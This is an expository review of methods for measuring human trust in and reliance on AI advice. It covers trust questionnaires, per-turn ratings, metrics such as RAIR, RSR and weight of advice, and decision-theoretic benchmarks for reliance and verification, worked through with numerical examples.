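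Only 6 of the 22 statements in the scale by Sun and colleagues concern the AI's competence, the one dimension of trust that predicted reliance in *Personalized to Persuade*. If the analyst's total score rose over a month, she might trust the AI's work more or might just enjoy talking to it more, so her scores on the separate dimensions are more informative than the total.

### Long questionnaires or frequent questions

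Rating twelve statements at each of twenty turns would mean giving 240 answers in one afternoon. A single questionnaire at the end avoids this but can miss most of the changes in trust along the way. Suppose the analyst would have rated her trust at 6 for the first seven turns, at 3 when she found the invented figure, and at 5 by the end. The final questionnaire would record only the 5. Studies and mathematical models of how people lose and regain trust need the whole series of ratings.

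McGrath and colleagues shortened a trust questionnaire to three statements, which cover the user's confidence in the AI assistant, its reliability and whether the user can trust it. They chose the statements that best matched the full questionnaire and best predicted people's intentions to use the AI. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the short version distinguished good assistants from bad ones and predicted intentions about as well as the full questionnaire did. It contains no distrust statements, so it cannot identify users who both trust and distrust an AI. McGrath and colleagues intended it for repeated use, but each participant in these studies rated one description once, so the studies did not test whether it can track changes in a person's trust.

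Many researchers shorten the questionnaire to a single question, which makes the measurement noisier. If each answer contains a random error of about one point, and the errors are independent, averaging three answers reduces the error to 0.58 points and averaging twelve reduces it to 0.29. In practice averaging helps less, because someone who misjudges one statement will probably misjudge similar ones in the same direction.

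*Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues, 2025) compared single questions, questionnaires and trust games as ways to measure trust over time. Its 228 participants used a simulated AI system for stock-market investments. In a trust game, people decide how much money to entrust to another party that may or may not reward them for it, and the amount serves as the measure. Only the questionnaires detected changes in trust. The trust games tracked changes in reliance, which makes sense because handing over money is an act and depends on a person's appetite for risk as well as on their trust.

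This result weakens the case for asking a single question at every turn, but it comes from one experiment with a simulated investment system. A single question that misses a small change might still detect a larger change, or a small one in a larger sample.

### An essay with a rating at every turn

The most detailed record of trust within a conversation comes from Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*. They asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay with the help of GPT-4.1. Participants had 30 minutes to write at least 300 words on a question from an American school examination, and could ask the AI for anything from a synonym to a complete draft. Those whose essays ranked in the best tenth received double pay. All participants were native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month. They sent 1,410 prompts in total, an average of 4.67 each,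 ranging from 1 to 25.

Before each new prompt, and again at the end, the interface locked the chat and the essay until the participant had given two ratings from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Completely"). One was how much they trusted the AI, at that point, "to support you in completing this writing task". The other measured self-efficacy, a user's belief that they can do the task without the AI, by asking how confident they were in their ability "to complete this writing task on your own". Because the ratings came just before the next prompt, participants could first read the AI's last reply and work it into the essay.

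Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, while self-efficacy fell by 0.115. Over an average session, each changed by about half a point. Self-efficacy fell more slowly among people who trusted the AI more. For someone whose trust was one point above average, the estimated fall was 0.077 points per turn. Park and colleagues suggest that people lost confidence by comparing themselves with an AI that produced polished text in seconds. But no one in the experiment wrote an essay without the AI, so the difficulty of the question or tiredness may also have lowered their confidence.

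To decide which individuals had really changed, Park and colleagues used the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference between two ratings that random error would rarely produce. The standard formula is:

minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the random error in one rating. The formula includes √2 because both ratings contain error, and 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. The threshold was 2.037 points for trust and 2.080 for self-efficacy, which implies a typical error of about three-quarters of a point in each rating. Since participants could only give whole numbers, Park and colleagues rounded the threshold down to 2. A threshold of 3 would have missed too many changes on a seven-point scale.

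They then sorted each participant's trust trajectory (their ratings over time) into one of five types, and did the same for self-efficacy. Each trajectory began with a rating from before the task.

| Type | Definition | Trust | Self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Ends within 1 point of the start, with no 2-point move in between | 76.5% | 56.6% |
| Increase | Ends at least 2 points higher | 15.6% | 4.0% |
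| Decrease | Ends at least 2 points lower | 1.0% | 27.5% |
| Recovery | Falls at least 2 points, then returns to within 1 point of the start | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Reversion | Rises at least 2 points, then returns to within 1 point of the start | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Trust could rise on average while three-quarters of users were stable because "stable" means that the researchers could not tell a user's change from random error. At 0.111 points per turn, a user would need 18 turns to move two points, and most people sent far fewer prompts. The number of turns also affects the other categories. Someone who sent one prompt gave only one rating during the task and could not count as a recovery, while someone who sent 25 had many chances to cross the threshold by accident.

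Asking at every turn was most useful for measuring self-efficacy. A before-and-after comparison would have grouped the 33 people who lost confidence and regained it with those whose confidence never changed. The people who regained confidence made more requests for feedback on their own writing than those whose confidence fell and stayed low. People whose confidence stayed low asked the AI to edit their text more often than those with stable confidence did, and more often went from asking for a draft to asking for edits. This does not show that asking for edits reduces confidence, since people who already doubt their writing have more reason to ask for them.

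Park and colleagues also measured how much of the AI's original wording and meaning ended up in each essay, excluding anything the participant had written first. They asked participants how much they felt like the author and how much they felt in control. Compared with the stable group, people with falling self-efficacy used more of the AI's material and felt less ownership and control. The recovery group's sense of ownership was in between.

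Trust trajectories showed no such pattern. None of the authorship measures differed detectably between people whose trust increased and people whose trust was stable. But the stable group also trusted the AI more throughout, averaging 6.25 compared with 5.62, so the comparison cannot separate the direction of trust from its level. It therefore does not show that trust is unrelated to how much people take from an AI.

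### What could distort the ratings

Average trust across all ratings was 6.0 out of 7, which left little room for increases. Participants who started at 6 or 7 could not rise by the two points needed to count as an increase, so the highest starting score in the increase group was 5. Park and colleagues report that trust increased mainly among people who began with less of it, but the scale alone would have produced some of that pattern. A user who reached 7 at the second turn also could not report even greater trust at the tenth. This ceiling cannot explain why only three people's trust decreased, since almost everyone had plenty of room to fall.

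The interface also showed each person's previous rating. Park and colleagues included it to help people judge how their feelings had changed, and it may well have removed some random variation. But it could equally have encouraged people to repeat their last answer, which would make trust look more stable than it was. Park and colleagues did not run a version without the display, so the size of its effect is unknown.

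The question also changed between ratings. The rating before the task was about trust in language models in general for academic English writing, whereas the later ratings were about this AI and this essay. A person might give language models in general a 4 and the one they were using a 6 without having changed their mind. Since the trajectory types depend on the starting score, some of the "increases" may have come from the change of question.

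Measuring something can also change it, an effect called reactivity. When asked afterwards, 76.7% of participants said that the ratings had not affected how they used the AI, while 19.2% found them distracting or said they had become more mindful of their choices. Distracted writers might send fewer prompts to avoid the interruptions, while more mindful ones might read the AI's replies more critically than usual. People may also not notice such effects in themselves, so 19.2% could be too low. A better test would randomly assign some participants to write without ratings and compare their prompts and essays with everyone else's. Park and colleagues suggest that future studies infer trust from typing pauses or eye movements, but researchers would first have to show that these signals reflect trust and not, say, the difficulty of the sentence.

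### Whether the rising trust was deserved

The experiment didn't measure how good the AI's help was, so even perfect ratings couldn't show whether users' trust was well calibrated. People whose trust rose may have been correcting an underestimate, or they may have been won over by fluent paragraphs with weak arguments. Park and colleagues used the essay grades to award bonuses, not to assess the ratings, and the grades would have reflected the writer's work as well as the AI's. Writers might also have rated their trust differently some days later, after hearing what readers thought.

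Park and colleagues suspect that fluency was partly responsible. An essay has no single right answer, and evaluating a revision properly takes effort, so people may judge it by how smoothly it reads and count each smooth reply as a success. Longer explanations had a similar effect in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

Participants sent 230 prompts asking for information, including requests for scientific studies to support an argument. People whose trust increased made proportionally more of these requests than people whose trust was stable. Checking whether the studies existed and said what the AI claimed would have shown whether the AI was a good source for these users or whether, like the analyst before her eighth turn, they had not yet caught it inventing a source.

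## Reliance on advice as a measure of trust

Researchers can measure trust in an AI by recording how often people follow its advice, rather than asking how much they trust it. If the questions have known answers, researchers can also tell whether following the advice was a good idea. Most of these measures are simple fractions, but they differ in which decisions they count, so the same person can look careful on one and gullible on another.

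### One hundred decisions

Suppose a person makes 100 decisions between two options in the judge-advisor design, where she gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. Her first answer and the AI's answer are both right in 50 decisions and both wrong in 8. Only the AI is right in 30, and only she is right in 12. Her first answers are therefore 62% accurate, and the AI's answers are 80% accurate.

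She keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. She switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 30 decisions where only the AI is right, and in 9 of the 12 where only she is right.

| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | final answers that match the advice / all decisions | 91 / 100 = 0.91 |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice / first answers that differed from it | 33 / 42 = 0.79 |
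| Overreliance | wrong advice followed / all wrong advice | 17 / 20 = 0.85 |
| Underreliance | right advice rejected / all right advice | 6 / 80 = 0.075 |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | switches to right advice / decisions where only the AI was right at first | 24 / 30 = 0.80 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | right first answers kept / decisions where only the person was right at first | 3 / 12 = 0.25 |

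Her final accuracy is 77% (50 + 24 + 3 right answers). The AI has helped her, but she would have scored 80% by copying it every time.

An agreement fraction of 91% suggests that she does nearly everything the AI tells her. But in 58 of those 91 decisions she had already chosen the AI's answer before she saw it. The switch fraction leaves out this overlap, which is why *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement. It still counts good and bad switches alike. Here are three people who each switch 33 times, with the person from the example in the middle row:

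| Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Agreement | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 3 of 12 | 91% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 89% |
| 24 of 30 | 9 of 12 | 91% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 77% |
| 21 of 30 | 12 of 12 | 91% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0 | 71% |

RAIR and RSR distinguish these people only when used together, because someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and someone who never listens to it has an RSR of 1. The person in the example looks sensible on RAIR because she switched in 80% of the cases where she should have, but she also switched in 75% of the cases where she shouldn't have. If she had picked her 33 switches at random from the 42 disagreements, she would have averaged about 76 right answers instead of 77. Treating each switch as a sign of trust gives an AUC of (0.80 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.525, so she was barely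 better than chance at telling when to switch.

The pair also does not show how often each situation arose. Final accuracy does depend on that:

final accuracy = (50 + 30 × RAIR + 12 × RSR) / 100

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who set out RAIR and RSR as a pair in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, call reliance appropriate only if the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. She fails that test because, with her RAIR of 0.80, she would have had to hold firm in at least 7 of the 12 cases to beat the AI. Scoring 1 on both measures would give her 92%, but they consider perfect scores a theoretical goal, since nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern. Her RSR rests on only 12 decisions, so holding firm once more would have raised it by about 0.08.

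In experiments, the two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with explanations based on the features behind a prediction. They also lowered RSR by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Whether the examples seem worth recommending therefore depends on which measure is used.

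A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference easily explained by chance. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people follow it more can raise their score, even if they are no better at spotting its errors.

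For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

If a judge first estimates a city's population at 200,000, receives advice of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, the weight of advice is 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5. A judge who moved away from the advice to 150,000 would also score 0.5, because the absolute values remove the direction of the change. Without them, that judge would score −0.5. Averages are also ambiguous, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway or from half of the people adopting the advice and the rest ignoring it. The measure also does not show whether a change was for the better, as Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under what influence*. In a two-option decision, it can only be 1 (a switch) or 0 (no switch), so its average is the switch fraction.

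### Eight combinations and three views

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers label these combinations in three ways. The last column gives the counts from the example.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
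| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
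| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 3 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 50 |

The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. The 8 decisions in which both were wrong therefore count as overreliance, although the AI did not change any of the answers.

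Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view leaves out the four combinations in which a person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, she has relied on neither. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a person to abandon a right answer and one that fails to correct a wrong one.

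Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) proposed the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. It measures how much the AI sways people's decisions and whether that does them good or harm. Its labels are easy to misread, since "beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for right advice, which the other two views count as a success.

These choices change the results. The person in the example followed 17 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, so her overreliance is 85% under the traditional definition. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 12 cases in which she was right at first. She switched to the wrong answer in 9 of them, which gives 75%. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as the share of all initial disagreements in which someone switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which gives 9 / 42, or 21%. The switch fraction is also ambiguous, because Campagner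 and colleagues use the name both for switches as a share of initial disagreements (79% here) and for switches as a share of all recommendations (33%). Readers can calculate whichever version they need if a paper reports the counts for all eight combinations.

The dominance view has its own measures. Dominance orientation subtracts changes for the worse from changes for the better and divides by all changes, which gives (24 − 9) / 33 = 0.45 on a scale from −1 to 1. Self-anchoring bias compares the odds that people keep a wrong answer despite right advice with the odds that they accept the correction. For the person in the example it is about 0.2, since she accepts most corrections. Campagner and colleagues calculated such measures for four medical studies with 330 practitioners and over 15,000 decisions. For decisions about MRI scans, self-anchoring bias was 6.94, so these clinicians were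 far more likely to keep a wrong answer than to accept the AI's correction, which agreement fractions could not have shown.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 took the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. Thirteen measured overreliance but only 8 measured underreliance, so the field knows more about users who accept wrong advice than about those who reject good advice. Twenty studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. We can infer little about an analyst who knows her market from a novice who cannot reject wrong advice about a loan application. Most studies also treated each decision as a one-off. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how reliance develops over time, or on generative AI, whose outputs often have no single right answer.

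### Does asking for a first answer change reliance?

RAIR, RSR and the switch fraction all require the user to give an answer before seeing the AI's advice. In everyday use, the AI often answers first. Researchers call this a one-step workflow, while the judge-advisor design uses a two-step workflow. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), it is not entirely clear how the choice of workflow affects people's decisions. Some researchers recommend the two-step workflow because it makes people think before they see the advice, and it reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment.

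Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found the opposite. They asked 300 people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made predictions and was wrong about four students. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the others had to make their own first. In each group, about half also saw an explanation listing the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction. Participants didn't learn which predictions were correct until the end.

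Participants in the two-step group had an estimated 1.6 times the odds of accepting wrong advice (logistic model coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first choice were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, and the task had no real consequences, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Still, asking participants for a first answer in order to measure reliance may change how much they rely on the advice.

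The workflow also affected how explanations influenced reported trust. On a 5-point scale, trust was higher with explanations in the two-step group (3.34 compared with 3.20) and lower with them in the one-step group (3.09 compared with 3.25). Since 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a sequential procedure, those studies' findings about explanations may not apply to a chatbot that simply answers. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing any such feature in the workflow people will actually use.

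### Reported trust and observed reliance

After the 15 decisions, participants in the same experiment filled in a trust questionnaire. Their trust scores correlated only weakly with how often they agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer (r = 0.25 for both), so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in each measure of reliance. People who felt they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI but relied on it just as much. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are distinct and that researchers should measure both.

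Participants agreed with the AI 73% of the time, but those in the two-step group switched to its answer in only 35% of disagreements. Part of this gap arises because participants tended to choose the same answers as the AI on their own, which could by itself give some of them a high agreement rate.

Noise probably explains another part of the weak correlation. Each agreement rate was based on only 15 decisions. If every participant had the same 73% probability of accepting each prediction, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.11 in their rates, and the observed figure was 0.125. Much of the variation between participants may therefore be random, which would weaken any correlation with trust. A trust score evidently predicts poorly how often someone will follow the AI over 15 decisions, but it could correlate more strongly with their general tendency to follow it.

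*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between participants' self-reported reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendation, which would account for 18% of the variation. The questionnaire asked about trust and people's intention to believe the AI. Lee and See describe a sequence in which intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are. This may be why the link was stronger, although the task was also different.

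Trust and reliance can also respond differently to the same change in an AI. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. RAIR was 39% when the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict and 30% when it didn't (p = 0.05), while RSR hardly differed (69% with highlighting and 72% without). Reported trust was also nearly the same, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without, so researchers who used only a questionnaire would have seen little sign that highlighting made a difference.

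The largest gap between trust ratings and behaviour comes from live conversations. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisors. Yet they allocated the charity an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

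Trust may still affect decisions despite this result. When advisors named an amount, humans and the AI both suggested about £36 on average, so the two groups would have donated similar amounts even if every participant had followed the advice exactly. The AI also affirmed what the participant was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, so participants could trust it completely and still have no reason to change their minds.

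### Measuring reliance in open dialogue

All of these metrics require an identifiable piece of advice and a final answer, and several also require a first answer. When the analyst drafts her report with a chatbot, the researcher gets a long transcript and a finished document. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts it as overreliance when people hand over a task they should have kept, but these people never form a first answer.

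Maier and colleagues solved this by asking for a provisional donation before the chat. Asking for a provisional answer is easy when the answer is a number, but impractical when it is a section of a report. Researchers can instead compare a person's work with and without the AI on similar tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival, once on the moon and once in a desert. In one of the two trials, they worked with a chatbot that defended a wrong ranking. The difference between a person's two scores indicates how much the chatbot worsened their ranking. It does not show which items they would have ranked correctly alone, so researchers cannot calculate a RAIR or an RSR from it.

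It can also be unclear what the advice was. When Maier and colleagues put the donation question directly to the AI, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation with participants, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70. Suppose someone starts at £30, hears a suggestion of £37 and settles on £34. The weight of advice based on that suggestion is 4 / 7 = 0.57, but a researcher who took the AI's standalone answer as the advice would calculate 4 / 67 = 0.06. Users influence the advice through what they reveal and ask, so two people with the same problem may receive different recommendations.

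One remedy is to fix the advice beforehand, as Jones and colleagues did, but this makes the AI less responsive than a real one. Another is to read the transcripts and record what the AI recommended. Maier and colleagues did this, using a language model for most of the coding, and found that the AI had named an amount in only 64% of conversations. The other 36% contained no figure from which to calculate a weight of advice.

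When advice arrives over many turns, it is unclear what counts as one decision. If the analyst accepts an invented growth figure at turn two and builds on it for six more turns, she could be counted as making one mistake or seven. Liu and colleagues note that a single round of conversation may not directly affect the final result, and that errors in the result are hard to trace to a particular round. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) divides a complex task into steps and scores reliance at each intermediate step as well as at the end. Participants who relied appropriately at the intermediate steps performed about equally well in every version of the workflow. A researcher could count the analyst's error only once by judging each later step on whether it followed from what she had already accepted.

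As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly correct, so "accept" and "reject" don't cover users who adopt only parts of an answer. The usual solution is to break the text into claims. If the AI's paragraph contains seven right claims and three wrong ones, and the analyst keeps all seven right claims and one wrong one, her overreliance is 1/3 and her underreliance is zero. This method treats every claim as equally important, although a wrong growth figure may do more damage than a wrong date.

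Liu and colleagues used a version of this method in their other two tasks. They planted 11 errors in a chatbot's account of a scientific article that participants had to summarise, and 20 in its suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen. They measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in each person's final text. This measure requires no first answer and allows for partial adoption. But the trip-planning chatbot gave false information only when participants asked about the relevant topic. Someone who encountered 8 of the 20 errors and kept 6 would score 0.30, despite keeping three-quarters of the errors she saw. A brief summary also has room for fewer errors, so terse writers may look more careful than they are. And because the method counts only errors, it would not detect users who also discarded correct information.

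Judging reliance from the final text also reveals overreliance too late to help the user. Liu and colleagues therefore logged clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and looked for patterns associated with high or low overreliance. In the trip-planning task, people in the high-overreliance clusters typically copied and pasted five or six times within a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those in the low-overreliance clusters did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. A program could detect these patterns during a conversation without asking the user anything. But the participants were under time pressure, and the researchers had made the chatbot unreliable. With an accurate chatbot, rapid pasting might be a sensible way to save time.

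## The rational benchmark and its limits

The person who made 100 decisions with an AI's advice got 77 right, but she would have got 80 right by copying the AI every time, which suggests she should have followed it more often. Yet she accepted 17 of its 20 wrong answers and rejected only 6 of its 80 right ones, which suggests she should have followed it less often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that real experiments produce the same contradiction. The paper compares the user with a rational agent who has the same information, and splits the gap between them into the loss from following the AI at the wrong rate and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

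### Splitting the loss

The rational agent is a hypothetical decision-maker that sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information. It picks the answer more likely to be right, but it can't come up with its own. Guo and colleagues call its expected score the rational benchmark. They compare this with a rational baseline, which is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and always following the user. In the example, the baseline is 80.

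If the available information always shows who is right, the agent resolves all 42 disagreements correctly and scores 92, the same as someone with perfect RAIR and RSR. Combining the user and the AI can therefore add at most 12 points to the baseline.

The user followed the AI in 33 of the 42 disagreements. A rational agent that had to follow it exactly 33 times would choose the 30 cases where the AI is right, plus 3 where it is wrong. With the 50 cases that she and the AI both got right, it would score 50 + 30 + 9 = 89. Both losses are fractions of the 12 points:

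reliance loss = (92 − 89) / 12 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (89 − 77) / 12 = 1.00

She lost 3 points by following the AI too often and 12 by following it in the wrong cases. The fractions add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline. Telling her to be more sceptical in general would address the smaller loss, but she would gain more from help recognising the AI's mistakes.

Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" in an unusual sense. They would say this user over-relies because she follows the AI in 79% of disagreements, while the rational agent follows it in 71%. Most researchers instead count the wrong answers she accepted. Guo and colleagues measure the loss in points because following the AI at the wrong rate may not lower her score. If she and the AI are equally likely to be right in every disagreement, she will do as well by following it 10% of the time as 90%.

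### How much the information reveals

Real information rarely reveals who is right in every case. Suppose instead that the disagreements fall into two recognisable groups, and the AI is right in 26 of the 30 in one group and 4 of the 12 in the other. The best policy is to follow the AI in the larger group and the user in the smaller one, which scores 50 + 26 + 8 = 84. If nothing distinguishes one disagreement from another, the best policy is to follow the AI every time.

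| What the information reveals | Benchmark | Best rate of following the AI | Best score at her rate | Points lost to rate | Points lost to discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right in every case | 92 | 30 of 42 | 89 | 3 | 12 |
| Which of two groups a case belongs to | 84 | 30 of 42 | 83 | 1 | 6 |
| Only the AI's overall record | 80 | 42 of 42 | 76.1 | 3.9 | −0.9 |

The same 100 decisions can therefore show too much reliance or too little. In the last row, she should have followed the AI more often, but she did slightly better than if she had followed it equally often at random. She may have been lucky, or she may have noticed something this coarse description leaves out.

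Guo and colleagues face this problem because each hotel review or legal question in an experiment is nearly unique. If they treat each case separately, the data contain a single correct answer for it, so the agent appears to know who is right. This gives an upper bound on the benchmark. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and let the agent learn only how often the AI and the user are right in each group. The figures of 92, 3 and 12 for this user are based on the upper bound.

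A reanalysis of three published experiments used the upper bound and checked its conclusions against the lower one. In a study of legal reasoning questions, Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational agent gained little from their answers, so the experiment had little chance of showing people and AI outperforming the AI alone.

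In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Spillner and colleagues found that answering first made people accept more wrong advice, so its effect may depend on the task and on which loss researchers measure.

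The split still does not distinguish between some causes. A user may follow the AI in the wrong cases because she misjudges the AI or because she misjudges herself. The method also assumes that she chooses one of two answers, so it does not suit tasks where she can compromise between two estimates, such as estimates of a city's population.

### What the AI adds to what the user knows

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe the same gap as a loss from the AI's contribution. They calculate that contribution as the most the AI's advice could add to the user's own knowledge, minus a behavioural penalty, which is the loss from using the advice imperfectly. The AI could raise this user's score from 62 to 92 if the available information reveals whether she or the AI is right and her first answers make the best use of what she knows. It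 raised her score to 77, so the penalty was 15 of the possible 30 points. A rational agent can always ignore useless advice, but a real person's penalty can exceed the potential benefit and leave her worse off than without the AI.

One cause is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a test result raises that to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. An AI that has seen only the same test result also reports 80%. If she treats its opinion as new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and becomes 94% sure. A chatbot often works from what the user has just typed, so its agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

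An AI's accuracy doesn't determine how much it can help. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices with one of two AIs of similar accuracy. The AI that used two features of the houses that participants could not interpret reduced their errors by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the AI that used only information they already had. The difference was small, though it was larger when highlighting showed people where the AI could add information. The paper also estimates that an AI's predictions about fake videos contained about 65% of the value obtainable from all the available information. The judgements people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, so they left much of its information unused.

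### When checking is worth the effort

So far the rational agent has chosen between answers at no cost. A user can also look an answer up, which takes time. Checking is worthwhile if:

chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of an uncaught error > cost of the check

Suppose a wrong figure in the analyst's report would take her an hour to correct later, and a five-minute search catches 90% of wrong figures. If 30% of the AI's figures are wrong, checking one saves an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 60 = 16.2 minutes, so she should do it. If 5% of the AI's sentences need correction and a bad one would take ten minutes to fix later, a check with the same 90% catch rate saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 minutes. A two-minute check would waste time, so she can reasonably leave the prose unchecked, even if one sentence turns out to be wrong.

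*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues that nobody can judge overreliance without first defining how much checking would be best. For example, a factory might spend a lot of effort finding the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI had missed. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that users themselves weigh how much checking is worthwhile, and that overreliance is a strategic choice about effort rather than an unavoidable habit of thought.

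Users' accounts only partly fit the rational benchmark. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they checked a chatbot's answers selectively, and a quarter described weighing the consequences of an error. But 38% said they always checked. If they do, they probably spend time on many answers that aren't worth checking.

A check also has to catch enough errors to be worth the time. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but some people checked only by asking the chatbot that had given them the information. If asking the same AI again catches only 10% of its wrong figures, the check saves the analyst an average of 1.8 minutes instead of 16.2.

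### Checks that pay off later

In a long conversation, an error can spread. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a chain of AI agents in which each step may introduce a new error or inherit one from the step before. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of introducing an error. In the long run, about 18% of steps are wrong if checks catch half of the inherited errors, and about 11% if they catch 90%. Without checks, nearly every step eventually goes wrong because nothing removes the errors. Errors spread less in real conversations, since many turns don't depend on earlier ones, but the model shows why the analyst should check a figure at turn two if she is about to build six turns of work on it.

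An early check can also show her how reliable the AI is and so improve her later decisions. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, include this benefit in the benchmark by calculating the cost of each action over the rest of the interaction:

expected total cost = expected cost now + Σ (probability of each observation × lowest expected cost from then on)

To use the formula, they start with the last decision and work backwards. In one of their scenarios, a partner is available for three jobs, of types X, Y and X. Delegating a job is free and reveals whether the partner succeeded. Paying for a backup guarantees success but reveals nothing about the partner. Failures cost 4, 8 and 12 on the three jobs, and backups cost 1.8, 2.6 and 3.5. The partner has a 70% chance of being good at each type of job. It succeeds 90% of the time at a type it is good at and 30% of the time at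 a type it isn't, so its chance of success on the first job is 72%. After that job, a software change may alter its ability at X.

If the partner succeeds at the first X job, its chance of success at the last one is 73.5%. Delegating the last job then has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, less than the 3.5 for a backup. If the partner fails at the first job, its chance of success at the last one is 51%, and the backup is cheaper. Delegating the first job therefore lowers the expected cost of the last one to 0.72 × 3.18 + 0.28 × 3.5 = 3.27. Someone who paid for a backup on the first job would lack this evidence and would do best to pay 3.5 for another on the last.

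| First action | First job | Second job | Last job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.27 | 6.63 |
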